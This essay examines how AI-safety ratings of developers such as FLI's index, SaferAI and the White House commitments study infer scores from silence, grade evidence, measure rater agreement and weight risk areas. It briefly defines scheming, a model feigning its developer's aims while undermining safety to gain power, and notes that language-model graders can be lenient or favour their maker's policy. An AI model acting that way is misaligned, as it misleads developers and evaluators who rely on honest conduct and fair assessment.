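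Suppose five companies' weight security truly merits scores of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 out of 10. Customers know these scores but not which company each belongs to. If no company discloses anything, customers assume the average, 6, for each. The companies at 8 and 10 therefore gain by proving their quality. Customers then assume an average of 4 for the remaining three, so the company at 6 gains by disclosing, and then the company at 4 does too. Only the company at 2 stays silent, so customers can infer its score. Even then, the right score for silence is 2, because that is the worst quality customers thought possible, and the worst possible quality need not be zero.

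The result depends on disclosure doing a company no harm. Suppose instead that disclosing sets it back by the equivalent of 2.5 points, because the information helps thieves or competitors. The companies at 8 and 10 still disclose. The company at 6 would be left with 3.5 if it disclosed, which is less than the 4 that customers assume for the silent group, so it stays silent. Three companies are now silent, including one with average security.

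Weight security probably resembles this second case, while bug bounties are closer to the first. A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws, so it cannot work unless they know about it. Eight of the 16 companies scored 0% on this commitment, which surprised Wang and colleagues because companies have good reason to advertise a bounty. Most of these eight probably had no bounty that covered their AI systems. Salesforce is less certain, because it runs a bounty programme but does not specify whether its AI systems are included.

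The argument also requires an audience that rewards good news. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces. But few customers choose a model for its developer's insider-threat programme. In the 2025 FMTI, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If Grossman and Milgrom's conditions held, the best of the five would have disclosed more to distinguish themselves from the rest.

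Companies must also be able to prove what they disclose. Outsiders cannot check whether a company monitors its staff, whereas a buyer can test a warranty by returning a broken product. A careful company has less reason to publish a description of its monitoring if a careless one can publish the same description.

Another condition is that the company has the information. Some companies, for example, may never have measured how much their training data overlaps with their test questions. This matters less for a safety rating, because failing to check for a danger is itself poor practice.

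Finally, the company has to know what information the rater wants. Wang and colleagues refined their criteria during scoring, so Salesforce could not have known that its 19 exercises would earn no credit without more detail about the risks they covered. A rater can infer more from silence after it has published its criteria or asked the company directly in a survey.

A rater can turn these considerations into an estimate. Let *p* be the chance that a company has a practice, before the rater looks at any evidence. Let *d* be the chance that a company with the practice publishes evidence that the rater then finds. If companies without the practice never claim to have it, the chance that a silent company has it anyway is

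*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose half of all companies have a bug bounty and half have an insider-threat programme. If 95% of those with a bug bounty disclose it, a company that doesn't mention one has only a 5% chance of having one, so zero is a good estimate. If 30% of those with an insider-threat programme disclose it, a company that doesn't mention one has a 41% chance of having one, so zero is a poor estimate. These percentages are invented, and a rater would struggle to establish the real ones, but it could use the same reasoning to decide in advance which criteria should score zero when a company discloses nothing and which should get a range of scores.

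A rater does not need to estimate anything when the criterion is disclosure itself. Seven of the 30 White House indicators concern public reporting, and all 100 FMTI indicators concern transparency. A company that has published nothing fails these indicators, provided that the rater searched properly.

### Documents the rater missed

Search errors weaken every inference from silence. In the bug-bounty example, if the rater finds only 80% of what companies publish, *d* falls from 95% to 76%, and the chance that an apparently silent company has a bounty rises from 5% to 19%.

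Wang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of documents but describe their sources as incomplete. Companies remove old documents from their websites, place important ones several layers deep, or never summarise what they did to keep a promise. After collecting key documents by hand, the researchers used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for evidence on every combination of company and indicator. They also considered search tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but found that Perplexity was the best at turning up new documents. They read the linked pages themselves before using them.

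The wording of a query can cause a search to miss things a company has disclosed. The researchers asked Perplexity what each company had done since the beginning of 2023 and told it to leave out earlier information. The answer could easily omit a security practice that a company had described in 2020 and followed ever since. Other parts of the search caught some older material, such as a 2019 announcement that earned Salesforce its point for protecting children.

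Comparing two independent searches can help a rater estimate how much it has missed, much as ecologists estimate animal populations. In the 2025 FMTI, the AI agent alone found information on 13 indicators per company, and the researchers alone found it on eight. Suppose both had found information on another 26. The agent would then have found 26 of the researchers' 34, or 76%. If it also found 76% of what the researchers missed, its 13 indicators would be out of 17, and both searches would have missed four.

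The figure of 26 is invented, and four would probably be too low, because a document that is hard for people to find is often hard for an agent to find too. But even four indicators out of 100 would be enough to reorder companies with close scores.

Companies can make their disclosures easier to find. Wang and colleagues praise a web page on which Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken on each. Such a page helps raters avoid mistaking a hard-to-find document for a missing one, though it doesn't prove that the actions were adequate. Raters can help by publishing a list of the documents they read for each company, so that a company wrongly given a zero can send a link to what they missed.

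## Expert judgement and fixed criteria

To turn its evidence into scores, a rater can ask experts to choose the grade they think each developer deserves, or it can write down in advance what earns each score and have its own staff apply those criteria. FLI uses a panel of experts, while SaferAI uses the most detailed set of fixed criteria. The White House study also used fixed criteria but allowed only yes or no answers.

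### How FLI's panel grades

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) prepare a grading sheet for each of the six domains. The sheet explains what each indicator covers and why it matters, then sets out the relevant evidence on each company. The sheets also summarise Chinese regulation, so that reviewers don't judge Chinese companies by American and European habits of disclosure. They list related provisions of the EU's Code of Practice and of laws in California, New York and Illinois, which FLI offers as background, not as a rubric.

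On 3 June 2026 FLI sent the sheets to seven people it had chosen for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Six work at universities, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who also heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

Each expert grades only the domains that match their expertise, giving every company one letter per domain and an optional comment. The grading sheets describe a standard for the letters but set no weights for the indicators, so in risk assessment one reviewer could treat the lack of human uplift trials as decisive while another gave most weight to outside testing. FLI averages the grades within each domain. It names the experts and quotes some of their comments, but keeps their individual grades confidential.

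### From a framework's wording to a SaferAI score

SaferAI has a checklist for each of its 65 criteria. A scorer compares a company's safety framework with the checklist and picks one of seven levels.

| Score | How the framework treats the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | Does not mention it |
| 10% | Barely acknowledges it |
| 25% | Addresses part of it, with few details |
| 50% | Addresses it moderately, with important gaps |
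| 75% | Addresses it well, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Addresses it excellently and comprehensively |
| 100% | Meets the highest possible standard |

Stelling and colleagues place the levels closer together at the ends of the scale because they think telling silence from a passing mention takes more precision than separating two middling efforts. The wording "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". On some criteria, a strong outside check can make up for weak internal practice.

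One criterion concerns risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. It requires a framework to clearly state a tolerance for each kind of risk the framework covers. The company can describe a scenario instead of giving a number.

| Company | What the framework contained | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Outcomes to prevent for each kind of risk, such as widespread economic damage from scams | 75% |
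| xAI | A limit of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but no limit for loss of control | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | A reference to "heightened risk of severe harm", with no definition | 10% |

Google DeepMind's low score is easy to accept because nobody could use its phrase to tell whether a risk was too high. The company also declined to set any tolerance for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

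The order of Meta and xAI is more debatable. xAI's figures give outsiders something definite to check, while people could disagree about what counts as widespread economic damage. xAI's framework lacked a tolerance for loss of control, but Stelling and colleagues write that Meta's framework did not mention loss of control. Because the tolerance has to cover each kind of risk in the framework, a company may score better on this criterion by leaving a risk out than by including it without a limit. SaferAI penalises such omissions under a different criterion. A reader could use the published quotations to argue that xAI should have come first.

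This criterion appears to carry about a quarter of the weight in SaferAI's overall score for risk tolerance. Meta earned only 10% for expressing its tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity, and almost every company got zero for explaining how it had arrived at its tolerance. Despite its 75% on this criterion, Meta therefore scored only 22% for risk tolerance as a whole, which was still the highest of the 12 companies.

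One researcher assigned the initial scores for risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and a colleague assigned those for governance. Two others then reviewed all 780 scores. The team published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions for improvement. But because the reviewers started from existing scores, the process did not produce two independent sets to compare.

Dividing the work this way also makes comparisons between dimensions less reliable. Different people gave the initial scores for Anthropic's governance (49%) and risk analysis (21%), and one of them may have been more generous. However, the median scores for the four dimensions all lie between 16% and 21%, so there is no sign of a large difference in generosity.

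### Yes-or-no scoring

Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no indicators because narrow questions leave less room for opinion and let scorers concentrate on a single boundary. SaferAI's scorers have to consider six boundaries for every criterion.

The drawback of yes-or-no scoring is that a near miss counts the same as no effort. Suppose developer Alder does 45% of what a rater wants on each of ten indicators, while developer Birch fully meets four and ignores six. On a graded scale, Alder scores 45% and Birch 40%. If the rater instead gives a full point for anything above halfway and nothing otherwise, Alder scores 0% and Birch still scores 40%. Wang and colleagues accept that yes-or-no scoring loses information, but point out that a rater can combine many small indicators into a finer score. Splitting each indicator into several parts would recover some of Alder's credit.

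A yes-or-no question can still require considerable judgement. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to identify the team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest-scoring companies overall, did not, though a rater with a lower standard for "adequate" might have given them the point.

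### How often two scorers agree

The two scorers in the White House study, who each had to supply a source and a quotation for every score, agreed 75.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to vague wording in the commitments, doubts about how the wording applied to particular companies, and differences in how much detail companies published.

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects such figures for agreement by chance:

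κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the scorers agreed and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. If each scorer said yes 53% of the time, the same rate as in the final scores, *p*ₑ is 0.53² + 0.47², or about 0.50. Kappa is then (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.51. The scorers' initial share of yeses may have differed from 53%, but a share of 60% would only lower kappa to 0.49.

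Wang and colleagues call their agreement of 0.51 "substantial". On the widely used scale from Richard Landis and Gary Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), 0.51 is "moderate" and "substantial" covers 0.61 to 0.80. These cut-offs are arbitrary, but other yes-or-no ratings have had higher agreement. In the 2024 FMTI, scorers agreed on 85.3% of scores and the average company earned about 58% of the points, which gives a kappa of about 0.70.

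Even 0.51 may overstate the reliability of the White House scores, because some indicators were very easy and others very hard. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, and none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Scorers could agree on such indicators without learning anything about how the companies differ. If two people knew only the share of companies that passed each indicator, *p*, and each guessed yes at that rate, they would agree on that indicator with probability 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*). On average, 8.5 companies passed each indicator, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so the guessers would agree about 69% of the time overall.

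Measured against 69%, kappa falls to about 0.2. This estimate is rough because it uses the final pass rates instead of the two scorers' initial ones, and the true figure would be higher if the initial rates were less extreme. Still, it suggests that the scorers agreed much more about which promises were easy to satisfy than about which companies had satisfied them, which is what a ranking depends on. The final scores come from a discussion among all the authors, which probably removed many plain mistakes, but no second team held its own discussion to compare with theirs.

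### What one panellist can change

Nobody outside FLI can calculate a similar figure for its panel, but a hypothetical example shows how much one reviewer could matter. If one of four experts grading a domain raises a company by a full letter, from C to B, the domain average rises by 1 / 4, or 0.25, and the overall score by 0.25 / 6, or about 0.04. In July 2026, a change of that size could have reordered only one pair of neighbours, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were 0.01 apart.

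If one expert graded all six domains and was a letter more generous to one company in each, that company's overall score would rise by 0.25. Four of the eight gaps between neighbouring companies in the ranking are smaller than that. An expert who is equally harsh on every company lowers all the scores but does not change the order.

The panel's highest scores have been stable. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 2.67, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08, and by July none of the three had moved by more than 0.07. But the July panel was almost the same, with Robert Trager of Oxford as the only new member, so this stability is weak evidence that seven other experts would have given similar scores.

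Experts are more likely to grade candidly if their individual grades are kept confidential. There are few experts on AI safety, and many of them may want research funding, access to models or jobs for their students from the companies they grade.

But confidentiality also hides how much the experts agree. A company would average 2.0 if four experts all gave it a C because they thought it mediocre, or if they split between two As and two Fs, perhaps because they care about different indicators. For each domain, FLI could publish the number of graders and the highest and lowest grades each company received, without naming the graders. Readers could then tell whether Meta's D+ for governance reflects a shared opinion.

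### What experts can take into account

The main argument for a panel is that a good expert can judge how the parts of a company's safety practice fit together. xAI's framework contains thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but FLI's reviewers found that it gives nobody defined authority to act on them, and concluded that the thresholds were "effectively non-binding". Under a rubric that adds up separate items, xAI would lose governance marks for the missing authority but keep whatever marks it earned for having thresholds. The reviewers could instead decide that the thresholds deserved little credit without someone to enforce them.

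Experts can also compare a company's words with other evidence, which is probably most important when assessing its culture. SaferAI has three criteria on safety culture, covering the tone set by leaders, attitudes to risk and whether employees can speak up. xAI averages 58% on them, second only to Anthropic's 63% and far above OpenAI's 15%, because its framework contained the right kind of language. FLI's reviewers, who had information beyond the framework, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

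A panel can even object to the questions, while a scorer with a checklist who had the same objection would have nowhere to record it. One of FLI's reviewers thought that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't explain how they choose which risks to test for. The reviewer also complained that the usual focus had lost touch with real risks, including deaths.

### What fixed criteria allow readers to check

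With fixed criteria, scorers have to answer the same questions about every company. If there had been a criterion on military use, for example, they would have had to give a score and a reason for all nine of FLI's companies, not just for Anthropic.

Published scores also let readers find mistakes, and SaferAI's paper contains one that affects first place. Its main table gives OpenAI 35% for governance, but the appendix with the individual criteria gives 39%. The criterion scores and weights in the appendix come to 38.75%, which supports the higher figure. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total, so the overall scores should be:

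| | Calculation | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 | 34.25% |
| OpenAI, main table | (32 + 28 + 38 + 35) / 4 | 33.25% |
| OpenAI, appendix | (32 + 28 + 38 + 39) / 4 | 34.25% |

On these rounded figures, the two companies tie. Stelling and colleagues report that Anthropic leads OpenAI by a point, but that lead may exist only because someone forgot to update a number. G42, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also have slightly higher governance scores in the appendix. These discrepancies are embarrassing for SaferAI, but they also show the advantage of its method, since no reader could have discovered a similar mistake if FLI had made one in averaging its experts' grades.

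A rubric is also more useful to the company being rated. Google DeepMind can read that it scored 10% on risk tolerance because it did not define "severe harm", and then define it or explain why it shouldn't. FLI publishes recommendations for each company, and some are specific, such as telling OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI can't find out how much that power lowered its rating, since the reviewers may not have weighed it separately.

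The evidence that fixed criteria produce consistent scores is mixed. SaferAI says it keeps its method fixed, but Meta's score for risk identification fell by ten points even though Meta had not revised its framework, so SaferAI's researchers must have applied the criteria differently.

### Judgement in rubrics and selection in panels

The two designs differ less than they seem to, because scoring against fixed criteria also requires judgement. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about whether a framework addresses a criterion "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%). If all 65 criteria had equal weight, changing one rating by this step would change a company's total by 25 / 65, or about 0.4 points. Lowering three of Meta's ratings by the same step would erase its one-point lead over Google DeepMind. SaferAI's researchers also used their own judgement to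 write the checklists and set the weights.

Applying a rule evenly to many companies also takes judgement. Wan and colleagues report that most of their changes to companies' first scores in the 2025 FMTI resulted from what the companies told them, but a few came from applying a criterion more consistently across companies. So some companies had at first faced a slightly different standard, even though the indicators were yes-or-no.

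A panel depends just as heavily on decisions its members don't make. FLI's staff choose the indicators, search for the evidence and decide what goes into each sheet. For the July 2026 edition, they added two indicators to the current harms domain, on serious incidents and on military use. The reviewers were free to weigh the evidence as they liked, but their comments on that domain dwell on these subjects, with examples such as the sexual images that users made with Grok and Anthropic's work for the Pentagon.

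Experts' own knowledge can protect them somewhat against a bad selection, but this protection is uneven because a panel will usually know more about Anthropic or OpenAI than about Z.ai. Publishing the sheets, as FLI does, at least lets outsiders point out what is missing.

### Mixed designs

FLI's safety-frameworks domain already combines the two approaches, since the panel works from SaferAI's indicators without having to follow its scale or weights.

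Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose a different mixture. The three work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They suggest seven criteria, which experts grade from A to F:

- credibility (whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it)
- robustness (whether it allows for uncertainty and failed safeguards)
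- feasibility (how hard the commitments are to meet)
- compliance (how likely the company is to keep them)
- empowerment (whether the staff responsible have the resources and independence they need)
- transparency (whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them)
- external scrutiny (whether outsiders review the framework and how the company carries it out)

The criteria are divided into 21 indicators, but graders need not score each one separately. To grade credibility, for example, a grader considers whether there is a clear account of how the framework would reduce risk, whether evidence supports that account, and whether other experts find it convincing, then gives a single letter grade. This gives experts more structure than FLI's single grade for a whole domain and more freedom than SaferAI's checklists.

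Stelling and colleagues object that a criterion like robustness doesn't specify which practices would satisfy it. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect graders to give inconsistent scores, especially in the middle of the scale. But they consider the vagueness partly an advantage, because nobody yet knows exactly what a good framework contains. For example, they imagine that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until the developer can formally verify that it is safe. A company with such a policy could earn an A for credibility while missing many of SaferAI's items on safeguards for released models.

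Who is right in this disagreement depends on how much people already know about managing the risks of AI. SaferAI is right to write practices from aviation and nuclear power into a checklist if they work well for AI. Otherwise, a detailed checklist could reward companies for adopting practices that don't suit AI.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways of using their rubric. The simplest is to survey independent experts, ideally more than 20. A larger panel gives a more precise average. If experts' grades typically differ from the average by 0.7 points on a four-point scale (an invented figure), the average of four experts has a standard error of 0.7 / √4, or 0.35. With 20 experts it is 0.7 / √20, or 0.16. But, as Alaga and colleagues recognise, few raters could find 20 qualified people with the time to read a dozen frameworks.

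The second suggestion is a Delphi study. Experts first grade on their own, then see the group's grades and anonymous summaries of everyone's reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and revise their grades if they wish. A reviewer who has missed an important document can learn of it from the others. However, workshops take a lot of organising, and participants may defer to the most eminent person in the room. This could plausibly happen on FLI's panel, which includes Stuart Russell.

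The remaining option is an audit against the same criteria. Auditors' access to confidential documents and staff would help most with questions such as whether the people in charge of safety have enough resources.

FLI's process resembles the survey, while the White House study used something like the Delphi method, with two initial scorers. A rater that uses the Delphi method should publish the grades from both before and after the discussion. The initial grades show how much independent experts disagree, and the revised grades are probably the better estimate of a company's safety practice.

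A rater could also divide the work by type of question. Staff could use a fixed list to check whether a framework contains a danger threshold, and a small panel of experts could judge whether the threshold is adequate, a question SaferAI's criteria do not cover. The experts would then spend their limited time on the questions that need their judgement.

### Language models as graders

Language models could make both tasks cheaper, and they are easy to run many times on the same text. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes a system in which three language models label a topic in a developer's documentation as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority label is used. But models can all give the same wrong label, so comparing their labels with those of human graders is more informative than checking whether the models agree.

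*AIReg-Bench* (2025) had ten language models judge how well 120 excerpts complied with the EU's AI Act, and compared their scores with the median scores of human experts. OpenAI's o3 mini agreed least with the experts, with a kappa of 0.624. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts on all but seven excerpts. This is a loose test on a five-point scale, because a grader who always answered 3 would come within one point of every 2, 3 and 4. Some models also gave higher scores than the experts, even though the researchers had written the prompts to discourage flattery. Such leniency might not change a ranking, but it would raise everyone's score.

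Models did worse at comparing AI safety policy documents. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) reports that their scores differed from human experts' scores by an average of one to two points on a five-point scale, while the experts mostly agreed with one another. According to the paper, this was probably because the models had no worked examples or detailed rubric. If so, models depend on fixed criteria even more than people do.

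*ES-Trace* (2026) is the closest available test to one of rating developers. It covers what developers disclose about the ethical sourcing of models that write code. On 80 cases, two human graders gave exactly the same score 79% of the time, and the language model matched the humans 69% of the time. On weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, the humans reached 0.87 with each other and the model reached 0.80 with them. The gap was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from 0.19 in the humans' favour to 0.02 in the model's, so 80 cases are too few to conclude that the model is as good as a second person.

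Most of these tests used models that are now well behind the best, and newer ones may do better. But the tests concern single criteria or short texts, whereas FLI's reviewers weigh up to ten indicators to reach one grade. For now, models are more promising as additional scorers for a detailed rubric. SaferAI could have a model score all 780 pairs without seeing the researchers' scores, then have people recheck the pairs where the two scores differ widely. This would supply the independent comparison that its process lacks, at little cost.

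A rater who uses AI models as graders would also have to consider which companies make them. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade AI models' answers to test questions, and found that they agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other. It did not have them grade descriptions of what a company does. If the same two models graded safety frameworks, each would be scoring its own maker's policy against those of competitors. Removing company names would help only a little, since a model may well recognise a well-known document from its training data. A safer check would be to have models from several companies score every framework and see whether any of them favours its maker.

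## Weighting risk areas and combining scores

Graders, whether people or language models, give a rater several scores for each company. Most raters then combine these scores into one total. To do that, they have to decide how much each risk area counts and whether a high score in one area can make up for a low score in another.

### What a weight means

The usual way to combine scores is a weighted average:

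*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The *x*'s are a company's scores in *n* domains, and the *w*'s are the weights, which add up to 1. A company that loses a point in domain 1 can restore its total by gaining *w*₁ / *w*₂ points in domain 2. The weights in an average therefore work as exchange rates between domains, although most people think of a weight as a domain's importance. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to ranking countries written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns about this mismatch between what raters intend and what their formulas do.

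The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives its six domains equal weight, so a point gained in one domain offsets a point lost in another. A company could abandon its research on controlling future models, fall from a D+ (1.3) to an F (0) in Existential Safety, and keep the same total by improving from a C (2.0) to a B+ (3.3) in Information Sharing. I doubt many readers would accept that exchange.

Equal weights need as much justification as any others. The OECD notes that most composite indicators use them, sometimes only because nobody has the evidence or agreement to support an alternative. It regards all weights as value judgements, including those derived from a statistical model.

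### When a failure cannot be bought off

A rater that dislikes these exchanges can use a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them. With equal weights the formula is

*G* = (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

A stricter option is a minimum rule, which sets a company's total to its lowest domain score. The OECD compares two imaginary countries, one that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another that scores 6 on all four.

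| | 21, 1, 1, 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 | 6 |
| Geometric mean | 2.14 | 6 |
| Minimum | 1 | 6 |

Under the geometric mean, raising a low score also increases the total more than raising a high one does. If the uneven country raises one of its 1s to a 2, its total grows by 19%, while the even country's total grows by only 4% if it raises a 6 to a 7. Under the average, both gain the same amount.

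The best rule for AI safety depends on how the parts of a company's safety practice work together. Suppose that to prevent a disaster, someone has to notice the danger, set a limit, build a safeguard and enforce it. Developer Alder has a 90% chance of getting each of the first three steps right but only a 20% chance of enforcing the safeguard. Developer Birch has a 70% chance at every step. Alder has the better average, 72.5% to 70%. But if the steps are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 0.9³ × 0.2, or 15%, for Alder and 0.7⁴, or 24%, for Birch. The geometric mean is the fourth root of that chance, so it ranks Birch first.

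SaferAI's four dimensions (risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance) look a lot like such a chain, which is a reason to doubt its plain average. Other practices substitute for one another. Stelling and colleagues allow for this on some criteria by letting good outside evaluations make up for weak internal ones, which is sensible if one good evaluation is enough.

The strict rules also have serious drawbacks. Six of FLI's nine companies have an F in Existential Safety. If an F counts as zero, all six get a total of zero under both the geometric mean and the minimum rule, so neither rule distinguishes Meta from Mistral. A minimum rule also lets one small scoring error decide a ranking. In AI Lab Watch's July 2025 scores, Anthropic led Google DeepMind by 27% to 21% overall, but its lowest category score was 3% and Google DeepMind's was 4%, so a minimum rule would put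 Google DeepMind ahead by one percentage point.

Raters can also use a power mean, whose exponent can be lowered to move the total from the average through the geometric mean towards the lowest score. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) point out that this reduces the problem without removing it, since companies with different profiles can still get the same total. Scores of 4 and 9, for example, have the same geometric mean as 6 and 6.

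A simpler compromise is to keep the average but cap it. FLI could rule, for example, that no total may exceed a company's lowest domain grade by more than one full letter. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a D+ in Existential Safety, so neither could score above 2.3. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would shrink from 0.38 to 0.02, and readers would see that its strong governance grade could not make up for its weak plans for controlling future models.

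### Three weighting schemes

| Rater | Weights between areas | Weights within an area |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | Six domains, one-sixth each | Each reviewer decides |
| SaferAI | Four dimensions, one-quarter each | Fixed, by the researchers' view of importance |
| AI Lab Watch | Seven categories, from 27% down to 6% | Fixed, by importance and by how informative the evidence is |

FLI acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping the grades consistent. SaferAI publishes the weight of every criterion, so a reader who disagrees can change the weights and recalculate.

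AI Lab Watch focuses only on averting catastrophe, and its weights reflect a view of how to do so. Risk assessment gets 27%, preventing scheming 21%, boosting safety research 14%, preventing misuse and preparing for extreme security 12% each, sharing information about risks 8%, and planning 6%. A scheming model pretends to share its developer's aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. Zach Stein-Perlman calls the weights largely judgement calls and endorses "the words more than the numbers".

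Combining importance and informativeness in one weight makes the weight harder to interpret. A category could get 12% because it is moderately important, or because it is very important but outsiders can observe little of it. The OECD warns that giving more weight to good data favours whatever is easy to measure.

Stein-Perlman's weights also have little effect on the ranking. With equal weights, Anthropic would score 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%. The only change in the order is that xAI, which scored 3% against Meta's 5%, would tie with Meta at 4.4%.

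A category can influence a ranking only if companies' scores in it differ. Preventing scheming has the second-largest weight, but no company scored above 8% on it, and it contributed only 0.6 points to Anthropic's total. Safety research has a smaller weight but contributed 9.5 points, more than a third of the total. Similarly, Existential Safety has a 17% weight in FLI's index but, judging by the letter grades, accounts for only 9% of the gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

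### Choosing indicators is already weighting

A rater begins assigning weights when it chooses indicators, because a subject with no indicator has a weight of zero. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes environmental sustainability among the dimensions of responsible AI. By contrast, FLI lists environmental costs among the harms that its Current Harms domain does not capture, so a company's energy use has little or no effect on its grade.

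An area's weight can also depend on how many indicators it has. The White House study weighted its 30 indicators equally, so public reporting, which had seven, made up 23% of the total score and the security of model weights, which had three, made up 10%. If FLI did the same with its 37 indicators, Information Sharing would make up 27% of the total and Existential Safety 11%. Averaging by domain avoids this, but each indicator then counts for more in a domain that has fewer of them.

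Three of the four indicators in the Governance and Accountability domain concern whistleblowing. If reviewers weigh the indicators within each domain equally, whistleblowing makes up 12.5% of a company's total score, while the three indicators on internal tests for dangerous capabilities make up 8.3%. FLI may not have intended to value whistleblowing more than testing. Its reviewers can correct for this, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

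Creating a domain is an even larger decision. FLI says that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address strategies for existential risk, but that it included the subject because planning for such risks has become urgent. This domain makes up one-sixth of the total score, though a rater with other priorities might leave it out.

FLI also asks whether companies have endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed, but among the nine companies' leaders, only Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, has.

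This indicator is one of ten in the Information Sharing domain. If the indicators in that domain were weighted equally, it would make up 1.7% of the total score, and a company that moved from F to A on it would gain about 0.07. That gain is small but larger than Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba Cloud. If the indicator were instead one of five in Existential Safety, it would count twice as much.

There is a reasonable case for counting the statement, since a chief executive who signs it takes a public position against the company's commercial interest. But a careful developer could oppose a ban, perhaps because it expects less careful developers to ignore one. An indicator like this partly measures agreement with a policy, so I think it would be better to report it separately alongside the grades than to count it toward them.

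### SaferAI's ranking under other weights

The four dimension scores that Stelling and colleagues publish for each company are enough to recalculate the totals under other rules.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (SaferAI's method) | 34.3 | 33.3 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Governance at half weight | 32.1 | 33.0 | 22.1 | 21.6 |
| Risk treatment at double weight | 35.6 | 34.2 | 21.0 | 21.6 |
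| Geometric mean | 32.4 | 33.0 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| Minimum | 21 | 28 | 15 | 11 |

Anthropic's first place depends on governance, where it scores 49% and OpenAI scores 35%. With governance at half weight, Anthropic's total is (26 + 21 + 41 + 24.5) / 3.5, or 32.1%, and OpenAI's is (32 + 28 + 38 + 17.5) / 3.5, or 33.0%. OpenAI moves ahead once governance makes up less than about 19% of the total weight. If OpenAI's governance score is really 39%, as listed in the paper's appendix, the companies tie when governance has a 25% weight, and any lower weight puts OpenAI first.

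Halving governance's weight is not an extreme choice, because SaferAI's 2024 ratings left governance out. OpenAI also comes first if risk identification or risk analysis counts double. It comes first under both the geometric mean and the minimum rule too, because its scores are more even. These results support treating the two companies as level.

Meta's lead over Google DeepMind is slightly more robust. Meta scores higher on three of the four dimensions, and Google DeepMind overtakes it only when the weight on risk treatment rises from 25% to more than 34%. Someone could defend that weight on the grounds that risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves. Meta also leads when the dimension scores are combined using the geometric mean or the minimum.

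G42's third place, at 24%, also depends on its governance score of 38%. With governance at half weight, G42 leads Meta by only 0.1 points, and without governance it falls behind both Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so it would be useful for SaferAI to publish this kind of test itself.

### FLI's ranking without Current Harms

FLI publishes only a letter grade for each domain, without the average behind it, so any recalculation is approximate. The table converts each letter to its grade-point value.

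| | Published total | Total from letters | Without Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.52 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Every total calculated from the letter grades is too low, apparently because FLI rounds each domain average down to a letter grade. An F can therefore stand for anything from 0 to just under 0.7. Mistral's published total implies domain averages that add up to about 2.0. Its D- in Information Sharing can account for at most 1.0 of that, so the rest must come from its five Fs.

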